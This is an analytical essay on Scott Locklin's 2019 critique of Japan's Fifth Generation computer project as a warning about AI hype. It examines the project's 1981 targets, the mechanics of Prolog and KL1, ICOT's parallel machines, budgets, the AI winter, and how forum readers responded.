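# Scott Locklin on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a warning about AI hype

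## What Locklin argued in 2019

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government research programme, begun in 1982, to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. It ended in 1992 without producing the reasoning, talking machines that people had come to expect. In 2019 Scott Locklin, a physicist by training who writes a blog on science and technology, retold the story as a warning. He thought the enthusiasm then building around AI was the same mistake.

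Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the programme at a conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. *Introduction to the fifth generation* describes the new generation as "the fifth, by their reckoning". On the usual count, the first four generations used vacuum tubes, single transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips that each held a very large number of transistors. The fifth would differ mainly in being designed to reason over stored knowledge. The logic programming researcher Warren (1982), in *A view of the fifth generation and its impact*, described the aim as "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". MITI funded the research, and the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo ran it.

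The design rested on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. For example, from the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, plus a rule defining a grandmother, it can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. MITI also had a diplomatic motive. Critics abroad accused Japan of living off other countries' research, so the ministry promised original work and said it would share the results with researchers everywhere. It planned no commercial products.

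People took the idea seriously partly because of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules written by people, such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect that infection." By the early 1980s, a few American groups had expert systems doing respectable work in chemistry and medicine. The reasoning was roughly that if hundreds of rules could do that, a machine that applied far more rules, far faster, might do much better.

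The Fifth Generation project went bad during an AI winter, a term that, according to an essay in Technology's Stories, commentators used for "a period of decline, pessimism, and low funding". The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the term to 1984, when researchers publicly debated the prospect at the annual meeting of the American Association of Artificial Intelligence. They described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from the field to the press, funders cut the money, and serious research stops. Something similar followed. The market for Lisp machines, costly computers specialised for a programming language that AI researchers favoured, collapsed in 1987. The Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military research programme, cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and expert systems were near their low point by 1993. The Japanese project's ten years ended during this decline.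 Reporting on its end, The New York Times counted among its benefits the hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers who had trained on it, a fair gain for a research programme but far short of a talking computer.

### The man and the blog

Locklin went through graduate school in physics in the 1990s, taking time off to consult when money ran short, and later worked with data. In *Conditional probability* (2026), he recalled that he only learned the subject properly when he had to calculate advertising impressions for work. His blog, *Locklin on science*, covers physics, diet, weightlifting, old ships and whatever he has been reading. His tone is abrasive, and he seems to regard that as a method. In *Conditional probability*, he quotes the American journalist H. L. Mencken as saying that "one horse-laugh is worth ten thousand syllogisms".

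Besides the Fifth Generation project, Locklin attacked quantum computing in early 2019, in *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit*, and he has not softened since. In 2025 he named a paper by Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus the year's best on quantum computing. In it, they replicated the field's factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. Another of his 2025 headlines includes the phrase "further examples of group madness in technology". In his December 2025 book reviews, Locklin wrote that science and technology advanced much faster when governments were not paying for them. He also agreed with Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of technology, that the great age of invention is mostly over and that the current excitement about AI is a "hypewagon".

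Those reviews came years after the essay, but the quantum computing piece suggests that Locklin already had the same attitude. He probably came to the Japanese project expecting a state technology programme to fail and a fashionable field to lack substance. He could still be right about this project, but his argument has to rest on the details of the case, since he would have reached much the same verdict on many others.

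### The argument

Readers quoted and summarised the essay at length in an online discussion. Without the jokes, the argument they report comes to four claims.

1. The Japanese planners promised computers that would understand people and converse with them, and nothing so modest as a better tool. One participant who defended the essay told doubters to go and read the original specifications. The planners, on this account, wanted something like the computer in *Star Trek* or HAL 9000 in *2001*, able to grasp meaning and do abstract design work. A voice assistant such as Siri would not have counted, because 1980s methods could more or less have produced one.

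2. Nobody knew which steps led to such a machine, so what MITI had was a wish and no plan. As one critic summarised the point, Locklin held that the great technical projects that succeeded had decomposable goals: people could split them in advance into known sub-problems and work on each. He complained of vagueness in the details too. The planners expected optical databases to make image search possible, and he could not tell what they had in mind.

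3. Experts, governments and the press believed in it anyway, and fear of Japan drove spending in the West. Locklin called it "hilarious" just "how certain people were about all this".

4. The same thing was happening again in 2019. The method was now deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on data, and the feared Asian rival was now China. The hoped-for result was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

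Locklin complained that people had sold the AI techniques of the 1980s as a way to build a thinking machine. The techniques themselves were real, and he did not say otherwise. For the technology behind the promises, he referred readers to the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which students were still using decades later.

Locklin's account of opinion in the early 1980s has decent support. In *Blast from the past*, the blogger rbielak transcribes an April 1983 *Daily News* article headlined "Japanese Computer Challenge", one of many of its kind. That year Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of the main expert system groups, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book on the Japanese plan. They predicted that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble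 if it failed to respond. American officials used the threat from Japan to win money from Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain set up its own programme, Alvey.

But "experts believed it" is too broad. Many people doubted from the start that the Japanese would make much progress. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two of the best-known AI researchers in America, warned of a coming AI winter at that 1984 meeting, only two years into the project. Locklin can fairly say that the believers won the argument over budgets.

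### The comparison with 1492

Locklin wrote that saying you will build "an intelligent talking computer" in 1982 or in 2019 is much like saying you will "fly to the moon or build a web browser in 1492". Readers argued over this sentence more than any other in the essay.

A clever person in 1492 could not have built a web browser, because there was no electricity supply, electronics, computer or network. That person could not even have listed what was missing, because nobody had the concepts. A king who offered unlimited gold for a browser would have had nothing to spend it on, and a court official who drew up a ten-year schedule for one would have had to invent the steps.

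Planning a thinking computer was closer to planning to lead the world in antigravity than to planning a Moon landing. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, no one had built a large enough rocket, joined two spacecraft in orbit, or brought a crew back through the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. But engineers could list these problems and assign each to a team that would know whether it had succeeded. The participant who defended the essay made the same contrast with Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and added that even fusion power is in a better position than the Fifth Generation was, because physicists can at least identify the obstacles.

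Locklin argued that the prerequisites were missing and that nobody could list them. The second claim is more damaging, because a sponsor can fix a known gap with money and time but can't set a meaningful schedule or budget for an unknown one.

If Locklin is right that the steps to an intelligent computer were unknown, nobody could promise one by a given date. Nobody could say it was centuries off either, because someone who cannot list the missing steps cannot count them. There might have been fifty, or only two, one of which already existed in a laboratory. The comparison with a Moon flight in 1492 makes it very easy to conclude that an intelligent computer was centuries away, but we know the Moon flight was nearly five centuries away only because it has since happened.

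### From the 1980s to 2019

Documents can more or less settle Locklin's claims about what MITI promised, what route it had to achieving it, and who believed it. He infers his claim about 2019 from a resemblance to that earlier period, so it also depends on several further assumptions.

The comparison with 1492 holds only if people in 2019 were after the same thing. Some were, and said they wanted AGI. But the comparison doesn't apply to much of the deep learning work of the time, which had narrower aims, such as recognising faces or translating text. Engineers doing that work had test scores and could see them rise.

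Locklin's argument also requires that the pieces missing in 1982 were still missing in 2019. His sentence treats the two years as though nothing that mattered had changed between them. The history of the Japanese project can't show that, because the project relied on a different method, logic programming. In logic programming people write the rules, so somebody has to know, and be able to state, whatever the machine is supposed to know. A neural network picks up regularities from examples, so its builders can leave unstated a good deal that nobody knows how to state. It was at least possible in 2019 that engineers could do without a worked-out account of what understanding consists of, which was one of the main things missing in 1982. Locklin needed an argument about deep learning itself to rule that out.

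Locklin's argument also assumes that nobody will reach a goal that can't be split into parts in advance. This is plausible for a ministry with a ten-year budget, but less so for a field in which thousands of people try things, keep what works and find out afterwards what they have built.

The similar hype around AI and the Fifth Generation project is weaker evidence for Locklin's warning than it seems. Others complained about AI hype too. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said at a conference in September 2018 that it was getting harder to tell "what's a real advance and what is snake oil". The magazine compared the mood to the dot-com boom. That comparison fits Locklin's argument poorly, because investors in the late 1990s lost a great deal of money on a technology that worked. Both the internet and the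 Fifth Generation project attracted overblown promises, and nobody could have told from the promises alone which would work.

All four claims are about what people can build and what they believe they can build. Locklin mocked talk of a "singularity", the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding, but none of the claims is about whether an intelligent machine would be dangerous if somebody built one.

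Locklin's warning therefore contains two predictions, one about hype and one about feasibility, and either could be right without the other. The first is that people would at some point lose faith in AI and withdraw their money, as they did in the late 1980s. The second is that a computer that converses intelligently would stay out of reach however much anyone spent.

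## What the project's own record shows

Locklin is right about the promise: the Japanese planners did set out to build a machine that would talk and reason, and they put numbers on it. MITI had asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center, a non-profit body known as JIPDEC, to work out what computers the 1990s would need. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo began work on the question in 1979. In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981), the committee described a computer whose intelligence would "approach that of a human being". The planners aimed to have prototypes by 1990, and these were their main goals:

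| Goal | Target |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS) |
| Translation | Several languages, 100,000 words, 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators |
| Expert question answering | Various professional fields, at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Speech | A dictation machine and a conversing machine, each handling 10,000 words |
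| Images | About 100,000 stored items, organised so that the computer could reason with them |
| Programming | Programs generated from a description in everyday language (no figure given) |

A logical inference is a single step of deduction, such as concluding from "all cats are mammals" and "Tama is a cat" that Tama is a mammal. The committee estimated that computers of the day could perform 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, so it was asking for a machine 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

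These targets differ in kind. Engineers knew how to go about making a machine faster and could measure the result. They could also measure a translation's accuracy, but a faster machine would not necessarily translate better. The image target is only a quantity, and storing 100,000 pictures would nearly meet it, even if the computer recognised nothing in them. Locklin's complaint about vagueness seems fair for this target.

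His broader claim, that MITI had a wish and no plan, is too strong. The committee laid out 26 research themes in seven groups, with a schedule of trial machines. The hardware half was a goal that could be broken into parts, in the sense Locklin meant. But the committee listed "machine translation system" alongside "data flow machine", as though the two were the same kind of job.

### How the machine was meant to reason

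The project's choice of logic programming surprised even people who worked on it. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, explained the choice by calling logic programming a "missing link". AI researchers were writing expert systems as rules, hardware designers wanted languages that could run on many processors at once, and logic programming seemed to suit both.

The family from the earlier example is enough to show how it works. A programmer enters two facts:

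- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chie.

The programmer then adds two rules:

- Rule A: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.
- Rule B: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is an ancestor of Y.

Somebody asks whether Aiko is an ancestor of Chie. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language and the one the project started from, works backwards from the question.

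1. It tries Rule A, which requires Aiko to be a parent of Chie. No fact matches, so it abandons Rule A.
2. It goes back and tries Rule B. It now needs a Z such that Aiko is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Chie.
3. The first fact supplies Ben as Z.
4. That leaves a smaller question: is Ben an ancestor of Chie? It tries Rule A again, which requires Ben to be a parent of Chie.
5. The second fact matches, so the answer is yes.

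The programmer never wrote a procedure for finding ancestors. Kowalski's group taught this style of programming to ten-year-olds, using rules of the same form about the parts of a bicycle. But when the programmer phrased the "part of" rule in the most natural way, Prolog listed the wheel and the brake set, then looped forever without reaching the tyre. When asked whether a pedal was part of a cycle, it answered no, because the program contained no facts about pedals. Kowalski called the assumption behind that answer "extremely dangerous".

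This appealed to hardware designers because one processor could try Rule A while another tried Rule B. Processors could also divide the two conditions in Rule B between them, but this is harder because the same Z has to satisfy both.

The search above has one dead end, but a serious problem has a great many, so speed alone was never going to be enough. If ten rules could apply at every step, for example, there would be 100 possible lines of reasoning two steps long and a million six steps long. In the time one machine takes to search those million lines, a machine 1,000 times faster could search a billion, which would take it to nine steps, only three more. The most ambitious reading of the 1981 target, a factor of 100,000, would have added five. In general, with *b* choices at each step, a machine *s* times faster searches log *s* / log *b* steps deeper.

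Discarding bad choices helps far more. Cutting the ten choices at each step to two lets the same billion lines reach about 30 steps. But somebody has to know which choices to discard and write that down, which was slow work in the 1980s. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of the American Strategic Computing Initiative, puts the effort at 20 person-years for the 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system. At that rate, the 10,000 rules in the Japanese target would have taken about 420 person-years.

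The American Strategic Computing program came close to being an experiment on this. Existing expert systems applied 50 to 100 rules a second, and the program promised 12,000 a second in a system of 30,000 rules. According to *ARPA and SCI*, the fast hardware arrived, but the expert systems didn't scale up to use it. The number of possibilities grew too fast for them to handle, and nobody found a practical way to write down what a human expert knows.

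### From Prolog to parallel machines

ICOT opened in 1982 with about 40 researchers on loan from industry. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, gave the speed of its first machine as 30,000 inferences a second, which JIPDEC itself considered ordinary. The machine was a workstation for the researchers, who wanted to write all its software in logic but didn't quite manage it. In a paper in Tarnlund's *Proceedings of the Second International Logic Programming Conference* (1984), ICOT engineers admitted that it seemed difficult, "if not impossible", to describe a whole operating system in pure logic. An operating system has to keep track of things that change, such as which window is open, and pure logic has no built-in notion of time, so they added objects with changeable contents to Prolog.

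Parallel computing caused a deeper problem. Ringwood explained in *Metalogic machines* that Prolog's designers had fitted it to a conventional processor, which does one thing at a time. Researchers at ICOT looked for a replacement among newer logic languages from abroad. Kazunori Ueda, one of the researchers, then designed a simpler language of the same type, called Guarded Horn Clauses. It became the core of KL1, the project's own concurrent logic language. Koichi Furukawa, who had helped to plan the project, considered this invention the most important achievement behind the project's success, in an overview excerpted in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

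In a language of this type, each rule begins with a test. Once a rule passes its test, the machine commits to it and drops the alternatives, so the processors never have to undo one another's work. Prolog, by contrast, answered the question about Aiko by abandoning Rule A and going back to try Rule B. KL1 didn't do this automatically, so a programmer who wanted such a search had to write it. To get a parallel language, ICOT gave up some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for reasoning.

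The hardware goal was one prototype with 1,000 processors. ICOT instead built five models, and *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists their maximum sizes as 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 processors. That makes 1,056 in all, but the largest model had only about half the intended number. *What is PIM?*, ICOT's 1992 summary of the machines, rates a processor in the two main models at 300,000 to 600,000 "reductions" a second (a reduction is KL1's counterpart of an inference) and the full 512-processor machine at about 250 million.

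This is within the 1981 range, at a quarter of the upper figure, but it is a flattering number. The test program only joined lists together, and the total appears to be the speed of one processor multiplied by the number of processors. Furukawa still expected the billion-inference machine to come later, based on the trend in hardware.

The best evidence that the machines did something useful comes from a theorem-proving program. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, reported that its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that it settled some open problems in the algebra of quasigroups. The speedup was a real achievement, because nobody can predict which branches of a proof search will grow, which makes it hard to keep hundreds of processors busy. But the calculation above still applies. With ten choices at each step, even perfect sharing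 among 512 processors extends the search by fewer than three steps.

### The money and the people

Two sources support the often repeated budget of about 54 billion yen. Kahaner's summary gives roughly 8 billion for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion for 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. Neither total includes a two-year follow-on project, which cost 1.3 billion yen a year.

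An extract from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in Creative Computing (1984) described $450 million of government funding as seed money that the participating companies would match and perhaps double. But Creative Computing reported in the same issue that the companies had so far contributed only staff, and MITI covered the whole budget every year. The companies were willing to send young engineers for a few years, a much smaller commitment than hundreds of millions of dollars, and they probably understood the project's prospects as well as anybody.

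A fair estimate is that the project trained hundreds of people. Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers, while The New York Times wrote that there might be thousands. Uchida's staff table explains most of the gap. In the financial year 1991, ICOT had 90 members of its own, and another 500 people worked on the project at contractors. About 30 researchers then moved to major universities.

### The verdicts in 1992

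The New York Times described the project in June 1992 as "fizzling to a close", in an article that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper said the industry had moved, leaving the project on a path that had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with where computing was heading ten years later. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT, replied that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had missed "such grand goals".

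Part of the defence was that the project's goals had always been different. In Furukawa's 1993 account, the goal was a set of technologies and a prototype with 1,000 processors running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. His account omits the targets for translation, speech and images. ICOT came close to the goal he describes, but measured against the 1981 table, it met only the lower end of the first row. Its later reports describe a theorem prover, legal reasoning and tools for genetics, but no machine that could hold a conversation.

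ICOT also invited foreign researchers to judge its work, and most of them were friends of the project. One was Ehud Shapiro, whose own language had influenced KL1. Shapiro (1992) joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise ICOT and ask MITI to keep it open. Their praise therefore deserves less weight than usual, and their criticisms more. Shapiro thought that ICOT had reached its technological goals but had shown only that logic programming was practical, not that it was better, as its supporters had hoped. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, said the project had greatly boosted logic programming research, but that its ten-year schedule of fixed phases and hardware deliverables had made it hard to change course.

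Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who had worked with ICOT since the 1980s, gave the bluntest verdict in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*. He concluded that one could build a whole computing system on logic programming, but that it was not so much easier to use that people would switch at once. He also concluded that special hardware gave knowledge-based systems no speed advantage over general-purpose machines.

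Uchida's figures support the last answer. All the major software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so the follow-on project had to rewrite it for ordinary ones. By November 1993, KL1 programs were running at 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment. If the tests were comparable, a single off-the-shelf processor was roughly three to twelve times as fast as one of the purpose-built processors of the year before. A committee that MITI set up to assess the results rated them highly as academic work but judged them too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years.

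### Doubt from the start

All of this was visible at the time. In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned of "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century", and looked forward to a robot that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories. In a savage review of their book, a critic in the New York Review of Books expected "some remarkable hardware" from the Japanese, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. The reviewer thought the prospects for anything like full success were "very dim" if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings.

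John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, also reviewed the book and was more precise. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would succeed, but that common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He also rejected an Apollo-style programme for the United States, because Apollo had begun with a plan that covered the whole project.

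McCarthy made Locklin's argument about decomposable goals 36 years earlier. His version is better because he separated the part of the project that engineers could plan from the part they couldn't, and the results roughly matched that division. Unlike Locklin, he concluded that money should go to basic research on many competing ideas, since nobody could tell which would matter.

J. Marshall Unger, a linguist who studies Japanese, argued in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) that the project owed much to the difficulty of handling Japanese writing, with its thousands of characters, on machines designed for the alphabet, and that AI would not remove the difficulty. The planning documents give some support to his account of the motive. JIPDEC's first image of the future office was one that processed Japanese in a natural way, and the ICOT engineers complained in 1984 that all computers so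 far had been based on Western cultures. But language was one motive among several, and it doesn't explain the project's work on a theorem prover.

### The project and the AI winter

The simplest story, that Japan's failure brought on the AI winter, does not fit the dates. ICOT was only about halfway through its work when the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987 and Strategic Computing cancelled new AI spending in 1988. According to *ARPA and SCI*, by 1987 Jacob Schwartz, who ran the Pentagon research agency's computing office, was about to end contracts with two leading expert system companies. ICOT's budget was still growing, from an average of 5.5 billion yen a year in the middle stage to 7 billion in 1989 to 1991, and the main project did not close until March 1993.

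MITI's 1981 announcement is more likely to have contributed to the fall in AI funding than ICOT's 1992 results. The 1992 *Evaluation Report* called several Western programmes a direct consequence of the project, including the American research consortium MCC and Europe's ESPRIT. Strategic Computing alone spent about $1 billion over its decade, according to *ARPA and SCI*, more than twice the cost of the project it was supposed to answer. Funding raised on a promise of machine intelligence within ten years was always likely to be cut when the machines disappointed, so the project probably helped make the fall steeper. It wasn't the only cause, because American companies were already making large claims for the expert systems they sold.

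The project's problems and the AI winter mostly had the same causes. Expert systems in both countries depended on people writing down what experts know, which remained expensive. Both countries also invested in specialised computers just as ordinary ones were improving very quickly. In the late 1980s, Lisp machine customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations, and by 1993 such workstations ran programs in ICOT's own language faster than ICOT's processors did.

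## How readers received the essay

In 2019 programmers discussed Locklin's essay at length on the forum Hacker News. Several had worked in computing in the 1980s and remembered things that ICOT's own reports leave out. Their accounts are firsthand, but they wrote from old memories and mostly without giving their names. Because they chose to comment, their views are not a representative sample of opinion.

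### What people remembered

One participant visited a Fifth Generation project in 1984 and was shocked by the open-plan office, where every two desks shared one text terminal. A programmer there was delighted to share with only one other person. A year later the visitor joined MCC, the American consortium, to work on Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people enter everyday knowledge by hand. The visitor saw only one office, which may have belonged to a contractor, and its equipment was not enough to judge the research by. Still, the scene is hard to reconcile with the unstoppable rival that American officials described to Congress.

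Other MCC veterans were fond of the place. One said that little had come of their own work there, but that they had written Lisp and Prolog for most of their career since. Another's program continued through a spin-off company after the consortium ended.

One reader, who was a very junior researcher during Britain's Alvey programme, remembered a mood of catching up or losing the war. They judged Alvey harshly because it made other projects very hard to fund and made collaborators compete with one another. Someone so junior would have felt the mood and heard the complaints, but not seen how officials weighed applications. The comment is decent evidence for Locklin's claim that fear of Japan drove spending in the West.

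A former student described the mid-1980s at Stanford, where Feigenbaum taught and which was close to the centre of the expert systems business, as "painful". The student recalled that expert systems were by then clearly only marginally useful, and that many of the faculty were in serious denial. The student could judge the professors' beliefs only from what they said, and may have grown surer of the memory with time. The student also complained that a system with too many rules is likely to contain contradictions, a technical point that doesn't depend on memory.

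One rule in a medical system might recommend penicillin for an infection, while another forbids penicillin to anyone allergic to it. A patient with both the infection and the allergy triggers both rules. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the builders have to find such clashes and write in exceptions. MYCIN's 475 rules make about 113,000 pairs, and the Japanese target of 10,000 rules makes about 50 million. Someone has to confirm which pairs are unrelated, even though most are, and a clash can also involve more than two rules.

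Another participant had taken a degree in Japanese because Japan looked ready to take over the world in 1989, a decision they now called foolish. They traced the project to the difficulty of typing Japanese. They went further than Unger, who later headed their department, by claiming the Japanese believed that only an intelligent machine could handle such a complex language. As a student at the time, they could judge the word processors, which they remembered as barely usable, but could not know the motives of a committee that had started work ten years earlier. By their account, typing became easy in the mid-1990s, once software used statistics from large collections of text to work out which characters a typist wanted. If so, solving the problem did not require a machine that understood Japanese.

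### Hindsight and decomposable goals

Several readers thought Locklin was judging with hindsight. They noted that successful projects had been bold too, including Apollo, the Manhattan Project, Bell Labs' work on the transistor, and ARPANET, the American military research network that led to the internet. One critic called Locklin's claim that the successes were easier to break into parts a "post-hoc just-so story". This critic compared innovation to a rare animal that almost never mates in captivity, and argued that a sponsor can provide clever people, money and an ambitious goal, but the rest is largely luck. Another reader supposed that if ARPANET had failed, everybody would have forgotten it.

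The essay's defender answered with the contrast to Apollo, whose engineers could name their gaps in advance.

McCarthy had already drawn this distinction in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), so the objection is less damaging than it would be if people had only started to draw it after 1992. Mockery from within the field also started early. In *The Australian Fifth Degeneration Project* (January 1985), Naish, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Melbourne, told a Prolog newsgroup that Australia had approved "a ten figure sum" for a rival project. In the joke, the government's share was nine figures, including the cents, which is less than ten million dollars.

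So Locklin's distinction isn't merely hindsight, but it is a poor guide to which projects succeed, because engineers can have a good list of sub-problems and still solve the wrong ones. Those who developed Japan's high-definition television, for example, presumably knew what a sharper picture required, and they spent two decades on it. The New York Times reported in 1992 that the system was reaching the market just as some engineers expected digital television to make its analogue design obsolete.

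The transistor and ARPANET pose the opposite problem for Locklin. One participant recalled that ARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind ARPANET, used to fund many crazy-looking projects by people who were clearly smart. Another thought that MCC and the Fifth Generation project had failed because their sponsors tried to plan research in advance instead of adapting as they learned. This argument is similar to Warren's complaint about ICOT's fixed phases. The same participant listed successes of the 1980s, such as the internet's core protocols and the Postgres database, many of which had government money but no goals set from above. Decomposability seems to be a good test of whether a sponsor can set a schedule, but a much weaker test of whether the research will succeed.

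### The science that went with it

Locklin's tone annoyed some readers more than his argument did. One, who had studied AI in the 2010s, asked who had benefited when the failure of a big project brought down a whole branch of computer science. Logic programming continued work begun by the logicians of the 1920s and 1930s, and the AI winter kept researchers from finding out where it led. This reader had found old Prolog textbooks in a university library and read in their prefaces that the language would conquer the world, thanks to the Japanese project.

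Another participant answered that the project had only benefited from the hype, and that people in the field could already see the fall coming. They said the laughter was aimed at central planning and at the American panic over a project that came to little. A former seller of expert system tools thought the AI winters were well deserved and had helped the field.

The timing supports the first of those answers, since the American market collapsed while ICOT's budget was still rising. But the complaint about lost science also supports Locklin's argument, though its author didn't intend it to. If inflated promises can drag down sound research when they fail, that is a reason to warn people about them. The complaint is a fair criticism of Locklin's manner, but it doesn't refute his account of the project.

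It is hard to say how much science the field lost. Prolog remained in use for some specialized tasks. One programmer in the discussion still used it to query graph databases, which store information as a web of connections, and thought it much better for this than the standard query language. In a later discussion on the same site, someone who had worked on a Dutch grammar program written mostly in Prolog said that no statistical rival came near its accuracy until the neural networks of the late 2010s. If this contributor's opinion of their own system is right, hand-written rules remained competitive at one narrow task long after funders lost interest in them.

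### Voice assistants and symbols

One reader objected to Locklin's treating 1982 and 2019 alike. The reader said that Siri and Alexa, the voice assistants from Apple and Amazon, already talked well and could nearly listen. The reader conceded that they had hardly any intelligence, but said there had clearly been a jump since 1982.

The essay's defender replied that the planners had wanted far more than Siri, and that Siri was "basically possible" in the 1980s with vector quantisers and hidden Markov models. A vector quantiser replaces each very short slice of speech with the code number of the closest standard sound, so a spoken word becomes a string of numbers. A hidden Markov model of a word gives the probability that the word would produce that string, and the recogniser picks the word whose model gives the highest probability.

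Those methods did exist, but "basically possible" understates the work that remained. A laboratory program that picks out a few words from a careful speaker can do far less than a telephone that takes requests from strangers in a noisy kitchen. The 1981 targets also included speech machines that handled 10,000 words, and by 2019 ordinary dictation software had surely passed that. So the objector is right about speech, but the planners wanted a machine that understood what people meant, which was the point of the reply.

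Another reader said it was too early to declare a winner. Deep learning was having a golden age, the reader said, but symbolic methods, which work on explicit facts and rules as Prolog does, might still prove to be the key. The reader cited the philosopher Jerry Fodor and roughly summarised his argument: intelligence is the ability to reason, and our best model of reasoning is linguistic.

One failed project can't refute Fodor's argument that reasoning has a structure like language. But even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people can write the structure down by hand, which is what went wrong in the 1980s. Cyc is a better test than ICOT because its builders worked on it for decades. In the later discussions, people who had worked on Cyc or followed it mostly described a very large store of knowledge that took enormous labour to build, and inference methods that didn't scale. Some still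 thought it could be useful for checking other systems. Fodor's argument would still hold if a machine could learn the structure itself.

### Searching images with a lens

The most instructive correction came from a reader who explained one way the optical databases that had puzzled Locklin could have made image search possible.

An image is equivalent to a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine, running in different directions. Its Fourier transform lists the strength of each pattern and its phase, meaning where the stripes fall. A picture of grass, an example from Laser Focus World's *Optical Computing* (2000), has many fine stripes, while a picture of rolling hills has mostly broad ones.

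A single lens can produce this list. Ozaktas and Kutay (2021), in *Optical information processing*, explain that when laser light carries an image, each striped pattern in it corresponds to light travelling at a different angle, with finer stripes giving wider angles. The lens focuses all the light travelling at one angle to one point. With green light (wavelength 0.0005 mm) and a lens with a 30 cm focal length, stripes 0.1 mm apart produce a spot 1.5 mm from the centre, and stripes twice as fine produce one 3 mm from it. The lens produces the whole transform at once, however detailed the image is.

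The reader put the time at a nanosecond, which is how long light takes to travel 30 cm. In the standard layout, the image sits 30 cm in front of the lens and the transform appears 30 cm behind it, so the time is closer to two nanoseconds. A computer using the fast Fourier transform needs about 5*N* log₂ *N* operations for an image of *N* points. For a 1024 by 1024 image, *N* is about a million and log₂ *N* is 20, which gives roughly 100 million operations, or 100 seconds at a million operations a second. The lens is about 10¹¹ times faster, or half that with the longer light path.

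The transform speeds up search by providing a shortcut to correlation. To find a tank in a photograph, a program can slide a small picture of a tank across it and score the match at every position. With a 100 by 100 picture, that takes about 10 billion multiplications. The shortcut is to multiply the photograph's transform by a filter made from the tank's transform, then transform the result back. An optical correlator does this with light. The beam passes through the photograph, a lens, the filter and usually a second lens, and a bright spot appears where the tank is.

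The reader was mistaken in believing that the lens loses the phase and that the method could therefore give only an upper limit on the match. A camera placed at the transform would lose the phase, but light that passes through a filter keeps it. The filter must also encode phase, a problem researchers solved in the 1960s with holography. They added a steady reference beam before recording, so that the recorded brightness depended on phase.

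So this was a sensible thing to try in 1981. Ozaktas and Kutay call the 1960s and 1970s a golden age for such systems, which processed radar data that digital computers of the time could not handle. *Holography Offers New Opportunities* describes later work at IBM that produced something like an optical database. Researchers could retrieve information from holograms by knowing part of its content, without knowing where it was stored. None of this proves that the Japanese planners had correlators in mind. The reader showed that Locklin's puzzle had a good answer, but Locklin could still complain that the planners hadn't given it.

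In practice, other parts of the process were always slower than the light. Bains reported in *OPTICAL PROCESSING* on a correlator that its makers expected to compare radar images with 300 filters in under 8 seconds. That is up to 27 milliseconds per filter, millions of times longer than the light needs. At that rate, one pass through the 100,000 images in the Japanese target would take about 45 minutes.

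In *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (2023), Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell built an optical Fourier transform device from off-the-shelf parts and compared its speed with that of ordinary software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. For a 1024 by 768 image, the optical device took 5.209 seconds and the software took 0.219 seconds. The device spent 99.599% of its time moving data in and out. Its connections were designed to refresh a display 60 times a second, so better parts would make it much faster.

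They also calculated how much faster 27 existing programs would run if Fourier transforms and convolutions (a close relative of correlation) took no time at all. The median program would run only 1.94 times as fast, because the rest of its computation would take as long as before. A program that did nothing but convolution, the nearest thing to image search, would run 159 times as fast, which is a useful gain but far below 10¹¹.

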